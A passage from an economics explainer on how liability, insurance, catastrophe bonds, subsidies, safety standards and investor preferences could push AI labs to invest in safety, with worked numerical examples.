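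Compulsory insurance collects money before an accident, so it avoids the problem of a ruined lab being unable to pay for the damage, but only if insurers can tell careful labs from careless ones. Trout favours strict but capped liability for a narrow set of catastrophes. A cap makes the risk easier to insure but weakens the incentive to invest in safety. In the example, a cap of 50 is enough to make safety work worthwhile if it costs 30, but not if it costs 40. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, according to Trout, but insurers are adding more exclusions as those losses grow.

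*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes ways to pay for larger losses. One is the catastrophe bond, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate that buyers demanded would give a lab's shareholders a public estimate of the risk. Another is to make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt lab can't. That would compensate victims and give other labs a reason to demand proof of safety from careless rivals, although the careless lab would still pay nothing extra.

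*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also mentions legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to expand punitive damages so that a company pays for the catastrophe a near miss could have become. The figure in the table assumes that near misses are as likely as accidents and that safety work prevents both equally often. A lab is still solvent after a near miss, so it can pay, but it also has a strong reason to keep the near miss quiet. Courts would also have to decide how much damage the near miss could have caused, which is much harder than counting actual damage.

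A subsidy doesn't bankrupt anyone, and Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies that benefit could help pay for it. But a careless lab could relabel its product training as safety work to collect the subsidy.

### Safety standards

A legal standard could require the work. The example lab would comply only if the expected penalty for skipping it were more than 10. A penalty of 40 is enough if inspectors catch more than a quarter of violators.

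Such a rule also makes investors pay more, rather than less, for a lab that can prove it does the safety work. If inspectors catch half of violators, a lab that skips the work is worth 70 − 20 = 50, while one that does it is still worth 60. Audits and disclosures that used to lower the valuation of a lab that cares about safety therefore raise it. Liability has the same effect when it is high enough and the lab can pay.

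Standards are less flexible than liability. If the work would cost one lab 70 and prevent only 60 of harm, that lab should skip it, but a uniform rule would force it to do the work. Regulators may also require whatever is easiest to inspect, as in the example with ten researchers. Tsoy warns that a very strict standard might drive a provider out of the market.

Which activity the standard covers may matter even more. In Gan's example, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common limit on speed. The safety requirement has a smaller effect because labs still gain as much by racing. For the same reason, Gan expects that the audits in the White House accord will not slow the race, although they could reduce risk by improving safety work.

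### Investors who care about other people

Signalling would lead to efficient safety investment without legal intervention if investors cared enough about strangers. If all investors treated a dollar of harm to others as 25 cents of harm to themselves, the safety work would be worth 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 to them. They would accept its full cost, but they would still need reliable proof that the lab had done it.

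If only some investors care, they could offer to pay the lab an extra 10 for doing the work. Society would gain 30, so this would be a good use of charitable money. But each investor would prefer the others to pay, and the sum could be large, since 10% of Anthropic's value at its listing was about $150 billion.

Diversified investors may want the safety work out of self-interest. Suppose half of the outside harm would fall on other companies in an index fund's portfolio. The work is then worth 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the fund's investors, in proportion to their holdings, which is more than the 30 it costs. The fund has to keep its shares in a careless lab, but it can vote and question managers.
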